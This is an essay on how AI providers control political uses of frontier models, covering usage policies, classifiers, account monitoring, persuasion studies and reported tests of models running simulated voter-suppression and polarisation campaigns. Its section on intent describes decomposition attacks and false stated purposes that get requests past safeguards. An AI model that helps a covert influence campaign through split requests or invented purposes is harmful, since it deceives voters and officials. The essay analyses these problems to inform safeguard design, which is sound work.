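# Dual-use access to frontier AI in politics

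## What is shared access to a frontier model, and what counts as offensive capability in politics?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run these models on their own computers and sell access to them. Individuals mostly use a chat app, while organisations often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Providers reserve some capabilities for approved customers, but otherwise anyone who opens an account gets much the same model. An anti-corruption group and a firm that runs fake voter personas can therefore buy the same help from the same company.

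A few weeks before an election, a voting-rights group might want to knock on doors in a district under its own name, while a marketing firm wants to reach the same voters through several hundred invented residents, for a client it will not disclose. Both use the same API to ask for the strongest arguments for persuading the district's undecided voters. The request contains no falsehood, and what they ask for is legal. The firm is hypothetical, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the operators of a since-removed account used the company's Claude models to profile voters in Malaysia by constituency and to manage about a thousand fake accounts on X.

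Wybitul (2025) calls this the grey zone in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Whether a grey-zone request does harm depends on who made it and for what purpose, and a provider can't tell either from the wording alone. It therefore can't use the wording to refuse the firm without also turning away the voting-rights group.

### Why the request goes to the provider at all

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it published the smaller versions first because it believed weaker models were harder to misuse, but anyone who downloaded one could use it however they liked. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let approved users send requests through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam), and judged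 a third group case by case, which included writing social media posts. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this practice, in which users get the model as a tool without the information needed to copy or alter it. The developer can then watch how people use the model, change the rules and withdraw access, which it can't do with an open-weight model that people download and run themselves. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, count structured access among the academic ideas that went on to shape policy debate.

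### From account to answer

The provider may learn little about either customer when they open an account, though it can ask for more. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie for individuals, and a legal name, address and registration number for organisations, but the company asks for these only in a few use cases. A registration number confirms that a firm exists, but not who pays it or what it actually sells. The Malaysian platform, for example, presented itself as a vendor of counter-disinformation tools.

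Many API customers also build products for people the provider doesn't deal with directly. If the fake-account firm buys its text through another company's copywriting app, the provider's account is in the app maker's name. Anthropic advises customers who build such products to consider assigning IDs to their users, so that they can trace a violation to a person.

Every customer is subject to a usage policy, the provider's rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not bar customers because of their industry, so a political consultancy may sign up like anyone else. Its prohibitions include fake personas that mislead people about where a message comes from and hidden sponsorship of messages meant to sway opinion. The group and the firm make identically worded requests, but only the firm's violates the policy, because the firm is using the answer to run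 a deceptive campaign. The written policy does not by itself give the provider a way to detect this violation.

The customer's software now sends the request, usually with standing instructions that the customer has written. The first safeguard is the model's training, in which the developer shapes what the model will refuse to do. The trained model responds to the text it receives, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and the request. Wybitul objects that all of this comes from the user, who can make it up. The firm can write that it is a voting-rights group. And since the same trained model serves both customers, a refusal trained into it to stop the firm will also block the group.

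Classifiers are automated systems that run alongside the model and sort requests, answers or accounts into allowed and suspect. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect specific kinds of violation, several of which run during the conversation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Anthropic also uses automated classifiers to enforce its election rules. But a classifier that checks one exchange has only the same text as the model, and a plain request for good arguments contains almost no evidence of misuse, while a request for the same arguments in the voices of forty invented residents contains much more.

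Evidence from patterns across many requests tends to build up over days, which is why providers keep records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum for its most capable models, even for customers who reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The stated reason is that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Anthropic's monitoring summarises individual exchanges, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account. The company says that automated influence operations, meaning hidden or faked efforts to sway opinion, may show up only in aggregate.

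The two customers start to look different only in their next requests. The group might ask for help with a leaflet and a volunteer rota, while the firm might ask for several hundred variations on one comment and, as in the Malaysian case, a way to keep renewing cookies and IP addresses so that fake accounts pass for real ones.

Some customers leave no such trail because the provider does not store their prompts and answers. Providers offer this "zero data retention" to eligible businesses, some of which have obligations that make it hard to let a supplier hold their data. OpenAI's safety systems for these customers originally assessed each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced an alternative that looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI only a signal about the type of activity, not the content. Anthropic's *Developing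 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar scheme in which the customer can hold the logs and its own staff review whatever the automated system flags. Anthropic designed it with banks and other large companies, whose obvious worries are stolen credentials and misbehaving agents. The scheme looks much less useful when the customer is running the deception, though real-time classifiers could still catch some of it.

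The last point of intervention is the account, where Anthropic may warn, slow down, limit, suspend or terminate a customer that it merely suspects of a violation. Suspension blocks further requests, but the customer keeps the arguments it already has.

### After the text leaves

Once an answer reaches the customer's software, the provider cannot directly see how it is used. The group may print the arguments on a leaflet and the firm may give them to its invented residents, but neither act passes through the API. Investigators can search the open web for matching text, but the results are patchy. Anthropic traced some output from four accounts linked to Russian state media, in one case to a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views, but could not tell what share of the outlets' material had come through Claude. In Malaysia, the operators' own dashboard showed engagement in the millions for one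 senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

Even with a complete archive of the text, a provider would learn little about its effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. The most likely explanation was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. So the provider sees the text, which seems to matter less to an influence operation than the accounts that post it.

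*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, divides misuse into three stages: someone gains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces consequences. AI providers work mainly on the first stage, and other institutions see more of the later ones. Social networks can remove fake accounts at the second stage, and courts can punish people at the third. Early controls tend to be less targeted and to block more legitimate use, so Anderljung and Hazell prefer later ones where those are enough. They make exceptions for especially severe harms and for cases where a provider can restrict a capability with little loss to everyone else.

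### The political capabilities

Offensive capability in politics is the ability to act against a political opponent or institution. The word "offensive" carries no verdict. A reform organisation, meaning a group that openly seeks to change laws or institutions, needs this ability as much as anyone, since it usually has an incumbent to dislodge or an official to expose. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, an essay of October 2025 by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gives examples of how campaigns, organisers and citizens already use AI for much of this work. The main forms are:

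- Persuasion, or writing messages meant to change votes and opinions. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, is using AI to create hundreds of ad variants for its clients. (How far such messages move anyone is a matter for experiments.)
- Voter targeting: deciding whom to approach, and with which message. Campaigns have done this with data for decades. The Malaysian platform did it with census data and millions of voter records, and aimed at divisions over race, religion and royalty.
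- Opposition research. RivalMind AI automates the production of candidate dossiers. The Malaysian operators produced dossiers too, on an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, and invented the allegations.
- Mining large document sets, such as contracts, company registers or leaked files, in quantities that no small staff could read. An anti-corruption group might do this with procurement records. An espionage operator whom Anthropic links to Russia did it with hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.
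- Automated pressure on officials. Resistbot, a chatbot that helps people write to their representatives, has had some ten million American users, by Schneier and Sanders's count. Conservative activists in Georgia and Florida used a tool named EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk, though its creator later denied that it uses AI.
- Intrusion into accounts, phones and networks. The same espionage operator took over WhatsApp accounts, and at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials were among the targets.

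Intrusion is generally illegal unless the system's owner has agreed to it. The other five are what campaigns, newspapers and pressure groups do all the time, and a democracy could not outlaw them without banning most political activity. They usually become unlawful when someone lies to people about how to vote, threatens them, conceals a sponsor whom the law requires a campaign to name, or uses personal data without a right to it. The details differ between countries, especially on personal data. Schneier and Sanders report that the United States has very few rules on AI in politics and little prospect of new ones, so a campaign or an ordinary citizen is mostly free to use the technology. They are not reassured by this, and give bulk challenges to voter registrations as an example of a mundane task that becomes pernicious when partisans automate it.

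Capabilities of this kind are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, but the term also has a narrower sense that fits politics badly. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models handle requests to get around unjust rules, counts knowledge as dual-use only if someone could take it from the answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting. Its categories include explosives, biological agents, money laundering, forged identity documents and computer intrusion. Of the six political capabilities, only intrusion clearly belongs on that list. Good arguments for undecided voters in one district are not dangerous in themselves. The harm in the firm's case comes from the several hundred invented people, so a provider that withheld the arguments would not address its source.

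### Identity, conduct and intent

When controlling access, providers can try to judge who the user is, what the user does, or what the user intends. Their systems routinely combine these criteria. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses all three when it defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by actors who hide their true identity or intentions.

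Sign-up checks establish identity, which is fairly stable and can be supported by documents. But identity predicts behaviour poorly: the marketing firm may be a properly registered company with a real director, while a small reform group in a hostile country may have good reason not to hand over anyone's passport. Usage policies regulate conduct, and account monitoring looks for it. Conduct is the fairest basis for judging someone, but the evidence arrives late, and some of it appears only on other companies' platforms. Intent separates the two customers when they send a prompt. No document certifies it, and a model or classifier that appears to judge it is inferring it from words the user chose.

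The term "bad actor" is also best defined by conduct, so that it covers any user who deceives, intimidates or breaks the law for political ends, whatever cause they support. A voting-rights group that invents residents to praise its campaign would be a bad actor, but a firm that publishes the same arguments under its client's name would not.

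## How much political power does the same model give each user?

A voting-rights group and a marketing firm can buy access to the same model and get the same arguments from it. How much each gains depends on how much those arguments persuade voters and on the staff, money and contacts it already has.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 19 language models could shift the opinions of tens of thousands of UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, and then rated the statements again. Their final ratings were compared with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points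 means that the average rating was ten points higher than the control group's, not that a tenth of the participants changed sides.

The effect in the average condition was 9.4 points. Conversations lasted about nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and receive the same pay. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, so a group that prints the model's arguments on a leaflet probably persuades voters less than one that lets them talk to the model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

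Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points, but this relationship was unreliable among models that AI companies had prepared for release. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The difference was in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a mass of text.

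Hackenburg and colleagues then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to open-weight models. It raised a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models.

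The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The team tested eight, including storytelling and "deep canvassing", a technique campaigners use in long doorstep conversations. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, such as their initial views, age or party, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

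The facts-and-evidence instruction seems to work because it leads the model to make more checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 with others. Each additional claim was associated with roughly 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

The claims also got less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 78% as accurate with other instructions and 62% with the facts-and-evidence instruction. The researchers estimated that a model optimised in every way they had tested would move people 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed 26.5 points, but nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods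 look like a by-product, because a large Llama model told to make information up became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Chatting with a model also changed people's views of candidates. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of political ads, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters a little over two points towards him, and repeat experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of about ten points, according to Smithsonian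 Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects were weaker but still present after a month, and the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

### Models against professional persuaders

A campaign can already hire people to talk to voters, so what it gains from a model depends on how persuasive those people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers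 and 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers.

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

The models' advantage came from speed. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

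In a separate experiment, the team worked with a UK fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After chatting with either a model or one of the firm's canvassers, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the model gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The gap in donations had also disappeared.

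### Running the whole campaign

Besides talking to voters, whoever runs a campaign has to plan it, open accounts, schedule posts and react when a platform blocks something. In 2026 Anthropic began testing whether its models could run a covert campaign unaided, and it published the first results that April in *An update on our election safeguards*. With safeguards removed, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly all the tasks. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, lists what that model could not yet do alone, such as managing a network of fake personas and coordinating what they post.

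Anthropic has since revised the test. The model now has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, with tools for acquiring accounts, posting and tracking results, while the simulation bans some of its accounts and limits how fast it can post. In one scenario the model tries to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it inflames divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives median scores out of 32 at the hardest level, for versions of the models with reduced safety training:

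| Model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be well below what an autonomous operation requires. Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range for the higher of two risk tiers. Anthropic reserves that tier for models that can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build trust with their targets and change their beliefs over a long period. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the scores are close to the maximum the test can measure and because Claude played the targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, puts that model slightly below Mythos 5.1.

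Ordinary customers do not get these versions, and the fully trained models refused both scenarios. The scores are also weak evidence about honest campaigns. A voting-rights group has no use for a network of personas, though it could use the same ability to plan several weeks of posts and adjust them based on the response.

### What campaigns and organisers already do

Lawful users mostly give AI smaller pieces of work. Push Digital's ad variants, RivalMind's candidate dossiers and Resistbot's letters to representatives are drafting or research that people used to do more slowly. A reform group with two employees can have a model summarise a long bill overnight or collect what is publicly known about a possible donor, work that larger organisations pay specialists to do.

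Text-message bots come closest to what the experiments measured. US campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and volunteers have used texting platforms for years to hold conversations with voters. Some campaigns now reportedly use AI for these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite NPR's reporting from July 2026 and a case study by Convos, a company in this business, of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. They note that covert influence operations reportedly hold such conversations too.

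A vendor's case study is weak evidence that the bots work. The Save the Children experiment gives a small charity or reform group better evidence, because participants gave away real money and the human competitors were experienced fundraisers. But the money was only a £1 bonus, and nobody has shown that a bot would do as well with large or regular donations.

### Outside the survey

The people in these experiments had signed up for a paid study, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected text can delete it. The typical political conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues say such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

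It is less clear whether voters mind talking to a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a study in which people in the US and UK imagined being contacted about an issue by a campaign with opposing views, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot. It reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. But labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. These findings are compatible, since a voter can resent a campaign for using a chatbot and still be persuaded by the chatbot's arguments. However, a resentful voter may not reply at all.

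A shift on an opinion scale also doesn't necessarily change a vote. Most of the large effects are on opinions about policies on which many people have no firm view. The effect on American voters' opinions of Trump and Harris was much smaller, perhaps because so many had already made up their minds, and it seldom changed how they planned to vote. Since the effects fade over months, a conversation in the last weeks before an election should influence the vote more than one months earlier.

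The 2026 study compared a model only with human persuaders who were strangers to the people they talked to. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and volunteers in small local groups often know the people they canvass. A group that replaced these volunteers with a bot could therefore end up worse off.

### Who gains most

The best argument that AI helps small, poor groups is that it supplies a skill they could not afford. If volunteers persuade about as well as the crowd workers did, a group that replaces them with a model goes from roughly 5 points per conversation to 13. A party that replaces professional canvassers with the same model goes from 7 to 13, so the group gains more and the difference in skill disappears. The party's other advantages matter less than one might expect, since detailed information about each voter added under a point in the 2025 experiments and the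 largest models were not reliably the best persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that cheap, capable persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals.

But the effect of a campaign also depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose the group can get 1,000 voters to talk and the party can get 100,000. If one unit is one person moved by one point, the group achieves 5,000 units without AI and the party 700,000, or 140 times as much. With AI, the group achieves 13,000 units and the party 1.3 million, or 100 times as much. But equal access also widens the gap between them from 695,000 units to almost 1.3 million, and the gap is what matters if they are on opposite sides of the same contest.

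The figures are invented, but the point holds whenever one side has far more reach. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each of them. AI may also widen the difference in reach. A campaign that relies on human canvassers is limited by how many it has. Once software does the talking, the limits are phone numbers, message fees and access to platforms, all of which a rich campaign can afford. It could also afford to contact voters repeatedly to offset the fading, though researchers have yet to test whether repetition works.

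Data adds little inside a conversation, but a campaign still needs it to decide whom to contact. Data also matters for training. The persuasion training in the 2025 study depended on tens of thousands of conversations in which the change of opinion had been measured. A large campaign could collect these by texting voters and surveying them afterwards. A small group would have to get them from somebody else, and Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. The large campaign's advantage may not last, because anyone who obtains a trained small model can run it cheaply.

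A model may also argue better for some causes than for others. In a commentary on the *Nature* experiments, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know" and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. Developers can also decide which positions their models will argue for. If they do, the company that supplies the model gains influence, even if it treats all its customers' accounts equally.

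A user who doesn't care whether the model's claims are true avoids the work of checking them. Listeners offer little protection. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, so lying brings no bonus in itself. The most persuasive set-ups in the 2025 study produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven were inaccurate. At 0.3 points per claim, an honest group that deleted the inaccurate ones would lose roughly 2 of its 16 points, though this estimate treats a correlation as cause and effect. The group could instead replace the false claims with true ones and lose nothing, but somebody would have to check the claims, and in a live conversation they would have to finish before the model's next reply.

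The marketing firm has a further advantage because it is willing to deceive people. It can use the model to run several hundred accounts for residents who don't exist. The voting-rights group can use the model to write to residents, but it still needs real people to agree to speak up. The fake accounts start without followers, though, so few real voters may see their posts.

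## Why can a provider not read intent from a request?

A provider would have to recognise the marketing firm before it could deny the firm its several hundred invented residents. Most of the provider's safeguards check only text, and much of what makes a political message harmful is not in the text. For example, a post might warn that the council plans to close a clinic and urge people to come to Thursday's meeting. A nurse who publishes it under her own name is taking part in local politics, while a contractor who publishes it under the names of 300 invented patients is deceiving the council about how many people care. The two cases differ in the sender, the name on the post and the number of copies, and the customer chooses all three after the model has answered.

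When two customers send the same words, neither a filter nor a more capable model can tell them apart, because the request doesn't contain the facts that distinguish them. Wybitul separates this problem from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Even a model that resisted every jailbreak would have no information about who sent the request.

In practice, honest and dishonest users seldom send identical requests. Someone running fake accounts may well ask for a post in the voice of a retired miner, to go out from a particular account on Tuesday morning. Such wording is evidence of intent to the extent that dishonest users choose it more often than honest ones. Intent is therefore hardest to read in requests from users who know what the filters look for, because they can easily leave such evidence out.

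### Splitting the task and inventing a purpose

Users can hide their intent with "decomposition attacks", which Wybitul describes as turning a request that a model would refuse into a series of questions that it will answer. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that the immune system misses it, but it may well answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which is one part of the same problem.

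The marketing firm can do this with less effort. In one conversation it asks what people in the district complain about. In another it asks for short first-person statements about the clinic, supposedly for a training exercise, and in a third for a script that publishes text from a spreadsheet at set times. Its staff then combine the answers. In virology, some of the pieces are specialised knowledge that few people need, which is why Wybitul proposes releasing certain categories of output only to users with matching credentials. The pieces of a fake-resident campaign are ordinary office work that shops, schools and charities ask for every day.

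Tests of single requests are weak evidence about this problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 100% of them appropriately and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8%. In simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, the figures were 94% and 90%. The two tests differ in more than the number of steps, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of splitting an operation into several requests. Both tests also depend on the testers knowing which requests are harmful. If the testers had put the same request in both halves of the first test, no model could have scored above 50% on that request.

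The other way is to give a false reason. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker can make it just as easily whether or not it is true. If naming a voting-rights group were enough to get an answer, everyone who wanted the answer would soon name one, and the provider could no longer learn anything from the claim. Wybitul also points to attacks that make a model less sensitive to context.

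Honest users may have less success getting requests accepted than liars. A volunteer in a hurry types one line with no explanation, while a firm that sends thousands of requests can learn which explanation works best. But later requests can contradict a false explanation. If a customer claims to be writing a leaflet and then asks for forty residents' voices, the provider has a record of the contradiction, provided it kept the first conversation.

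### Four grey-zone requests

Suppose a customer uploads 40,000 voter records and asks a model to group them by district, age and voting history, and pick out those who vote only occasionally. A voting-rights group would use the list to remind those people of the election date. Someone trying to depress turnout would pick the same people, because occasional voters are the most likely to stay home if they hear a false date or a rumour of long queues. The rules don't settle the matter either, since Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting.

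A second customer wants a file on a procurement officer, with property records, company directorships and the business interests of relatives. An anti-corruption group needs all of this to find out whether the officer has been steering contracts to a cousin, and so does a contractor who hopes to frighten the officer into signing a contract. Asking for the officer's home address doesn't show which one the customer is, because investigators also look for houses far beyond an official's salary. The contractor may not even need a secret, because true details about someone's house and family make an invented allegation printed next to them more believable.

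A reform organisation might ask a model for fifty versions of a letter to a regulator because it fears that the regulator will ignore identical letters. Its members can each pick a draft, change it and sign it. A lobbyist can put fifty invented names under the same drafts, and the regulator receives much the same pile of letters. Some cases fall in between, such as fifty real employees who sign without reading because their company asked them to. The model receives the same request in all of these cases.

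Translation may be the hardest of the four. A community group and a foreign operator might both ask for natural-sounding Vietnamese, the group so that older voters can follow its leaflet and the operator so that readers will take a post for a neighbour's. The model contributes no argument or facts, so a rule about content would catch very little. A provider that became wary of political translation in general would mainly hurt voters who don't read the majority language well.

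A provider that refused all four requests would prevent some harm but also block a good deal of ordinary political work. Whether refusing makes sense depends partly on how many of the people asking are dishonest.

### Rare violations and false alarms

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyzed 250,000 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes them as a random sample of US consumer chats from 21 to 27 September. About 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules.

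All three figures are shares of all US conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer app. In the sample, 0.51% is about 1,275 conversations and 0.002% is about five. The violation rate among election conversations alone would be about 0.4%, or one in 255.

By the usual statistical methods, a count of five in a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's 0.01% figure for people asking how to vote is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% figure is also an upper end, the sample may have contained only one violation.

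If the 0.002% figure is correct, a million conversations contain 20 violations. A classifier that caught 99% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.2% of other conversations would flag 19.8 of the 20 violations and about 2,000 innocent conversations, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. These error rates are invented for illustration and are generous to the classifier. The table compares this classifier with one that checks only election conversations, assuming that they include every violation.

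| What the classifier checks | Assumed false-alarm rate | Violations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 conversations | 0.2% | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 5,100 election conversations | 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 66% |
| 5,100 election conversations | 2% | 20 | 102 | 16% |

This follows from Bayes' rule, which shows how much evidence should change the odds. This classifier is 495 times as likely to flag a violation as an innocent conversation (99% divided by 0.2%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 495. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at about 1 to 50,000, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 100. Among election conversations, the odds start at 1 to 254, and the same flag raises them to nearly 2 to 1.

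A false-alarm rate of 0.2% is lower than the rate of about 0.5% in Wybitul's one example from practice, Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic system that screens requests and answers. At 0.5%, the first row of the table would contain 5,000 innocent conversations. Newer classifiers may well do better. But for half the flags to be right when screening all conversations, a classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 50,000, while still catching nearly every violation.

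A cheaper improvement is to send every flagged conversation to a slower, more careful model. If that model kept the flag on every real violation and cleared 98% of the innocent conversations, 40 innocent ones would still be flagged, and a third of the remaining flags would be correct. The second model would probably do worse than that, because it reads the same text as the first and may be misled by the same conversations.

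A classifier that looked only at election conversations would miss the invented patients, who are discussing a clinic. It would also miss an operation that stirs up hostility between religious groups if the operation never mentioned a vote.

The rate also changes with the calendar. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). At a 5% share and the same 0.2% false-alarm rate, the number of innocent people flagged would rise from 10 to 100 per million conversations. If violations also rose tenfold, two-thirds of the flags on election conversations would still be right. If violations stayed at 20 per million, only about one flag in six would be right. Anthropic reports that misuse remained rare. Most of the people wrongly flagged would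 be voters looking something up, since Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that Americans mostly use Claude for political information rather than recommendations.

What counts as a violation also changes. When Anthropic examined conversations before the 2024 presidential election, most of the violations it found were political campaigning. Because the blanket ban on personalised targeting is gone, a request that would have raised the violation rate in October 2026 might not raise it in December.

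The largest omission from the 0.002% figure is violations that nobody recognised, since it counts only requests that looked like violations to a system reading the conversation. That system would have counted the marketing firm's plain request for good arguments as innocent. If each million conversations contained 80 more such violations on top of the 20 visible ones, the classifier would catch about 20 in 100 violations instead of 99 in 100. The provider couldn't tell, because its counts would be the same.

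The sample also leaves out the API, where a firm running several hundred personas would be more likely to work. Anthropic gave a very different number in the S-1 it filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September came from customers who broke its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This figure covers every kind of violation and all revenue from each offending account, including revenue from harmless requests, so it doesn't show how much of the misuse was political. It does suggest that rule-breaking looks much rarer when a company counts consumer conversations than when it counts revenue from offending accounts.

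### Evidence from the whole account

A provider can, however, consider a user's requests together. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers watch for users who consistently produce inappropriate content and adjust their access. They argue that this may have little effect on most other users if the underlying classifier is reliable enough. A single request in a resident's voice could come from a novelist, but four hundred over three weeks, in the voices of the same forty residents, have few innocent explanations.

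A provider can detect covert political campaigns more reliably by combining independent clues, because each clue multiplies the odds. If one account in 50,000 runs such a campaign, and each of five clues is ten times as common in those accounts as in others, a single clue raises the odds only to about 1 in 5,000. All five together raise them by a factor of 100,000, to about 2 to 1.

But the clues have to be independent, and some of the obvious ones aren't. An advertising agency sends many requests, automates them and asks for hundreds of versions of each message, all because of the business it is in. If three of the five clues tend to occur together for that reason, they are worth about as much as one. The five clues then multiply the odds by only 1,000, which brings them to 1 to 50.

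High volume and automation are therefore weak evidence of bad intent in politics. Push Digital's hundreds of ad variants would involve both, and so would a chatbot that helps citizens write to their representatives. Fake personas are much better evidence. Honest campaigns have little reason to give invented residents ages, jobs and streets, keep their stories consistent for weeks and ask how to stop a platform from linking the personas. Researchers who study bots do have a reason, but they are few and can usually explain why they are asking.

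If the firm splits its requests across twenty accounts, each account looks small and harmless. The provider may still notice that the accounts share a payment card, connect from the same addresses or use the same standing instructions. Such shared infrastructure can also have an innocent explanation, such as twenty volunteers working in one office.

For the four grey-zone requests, evidence of intent would come from the customer's next request. The person with the list of occasional voters might ask for a text message giving the wrong election date. The contractor might ask the model to add a bribe to the officer's file, and the lobbyist might ask for fifty invented names and email addresses to go with the letters. The foreign operator might follow the translation with a request for replies to comments, written as if by a local. A reform organisation has no use for any of these. But the provider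 sees this evidence only if the customer takes the next step with the same provider, and some steps, such as inventing fifty names, don't require a model.

### What account monitoring misses

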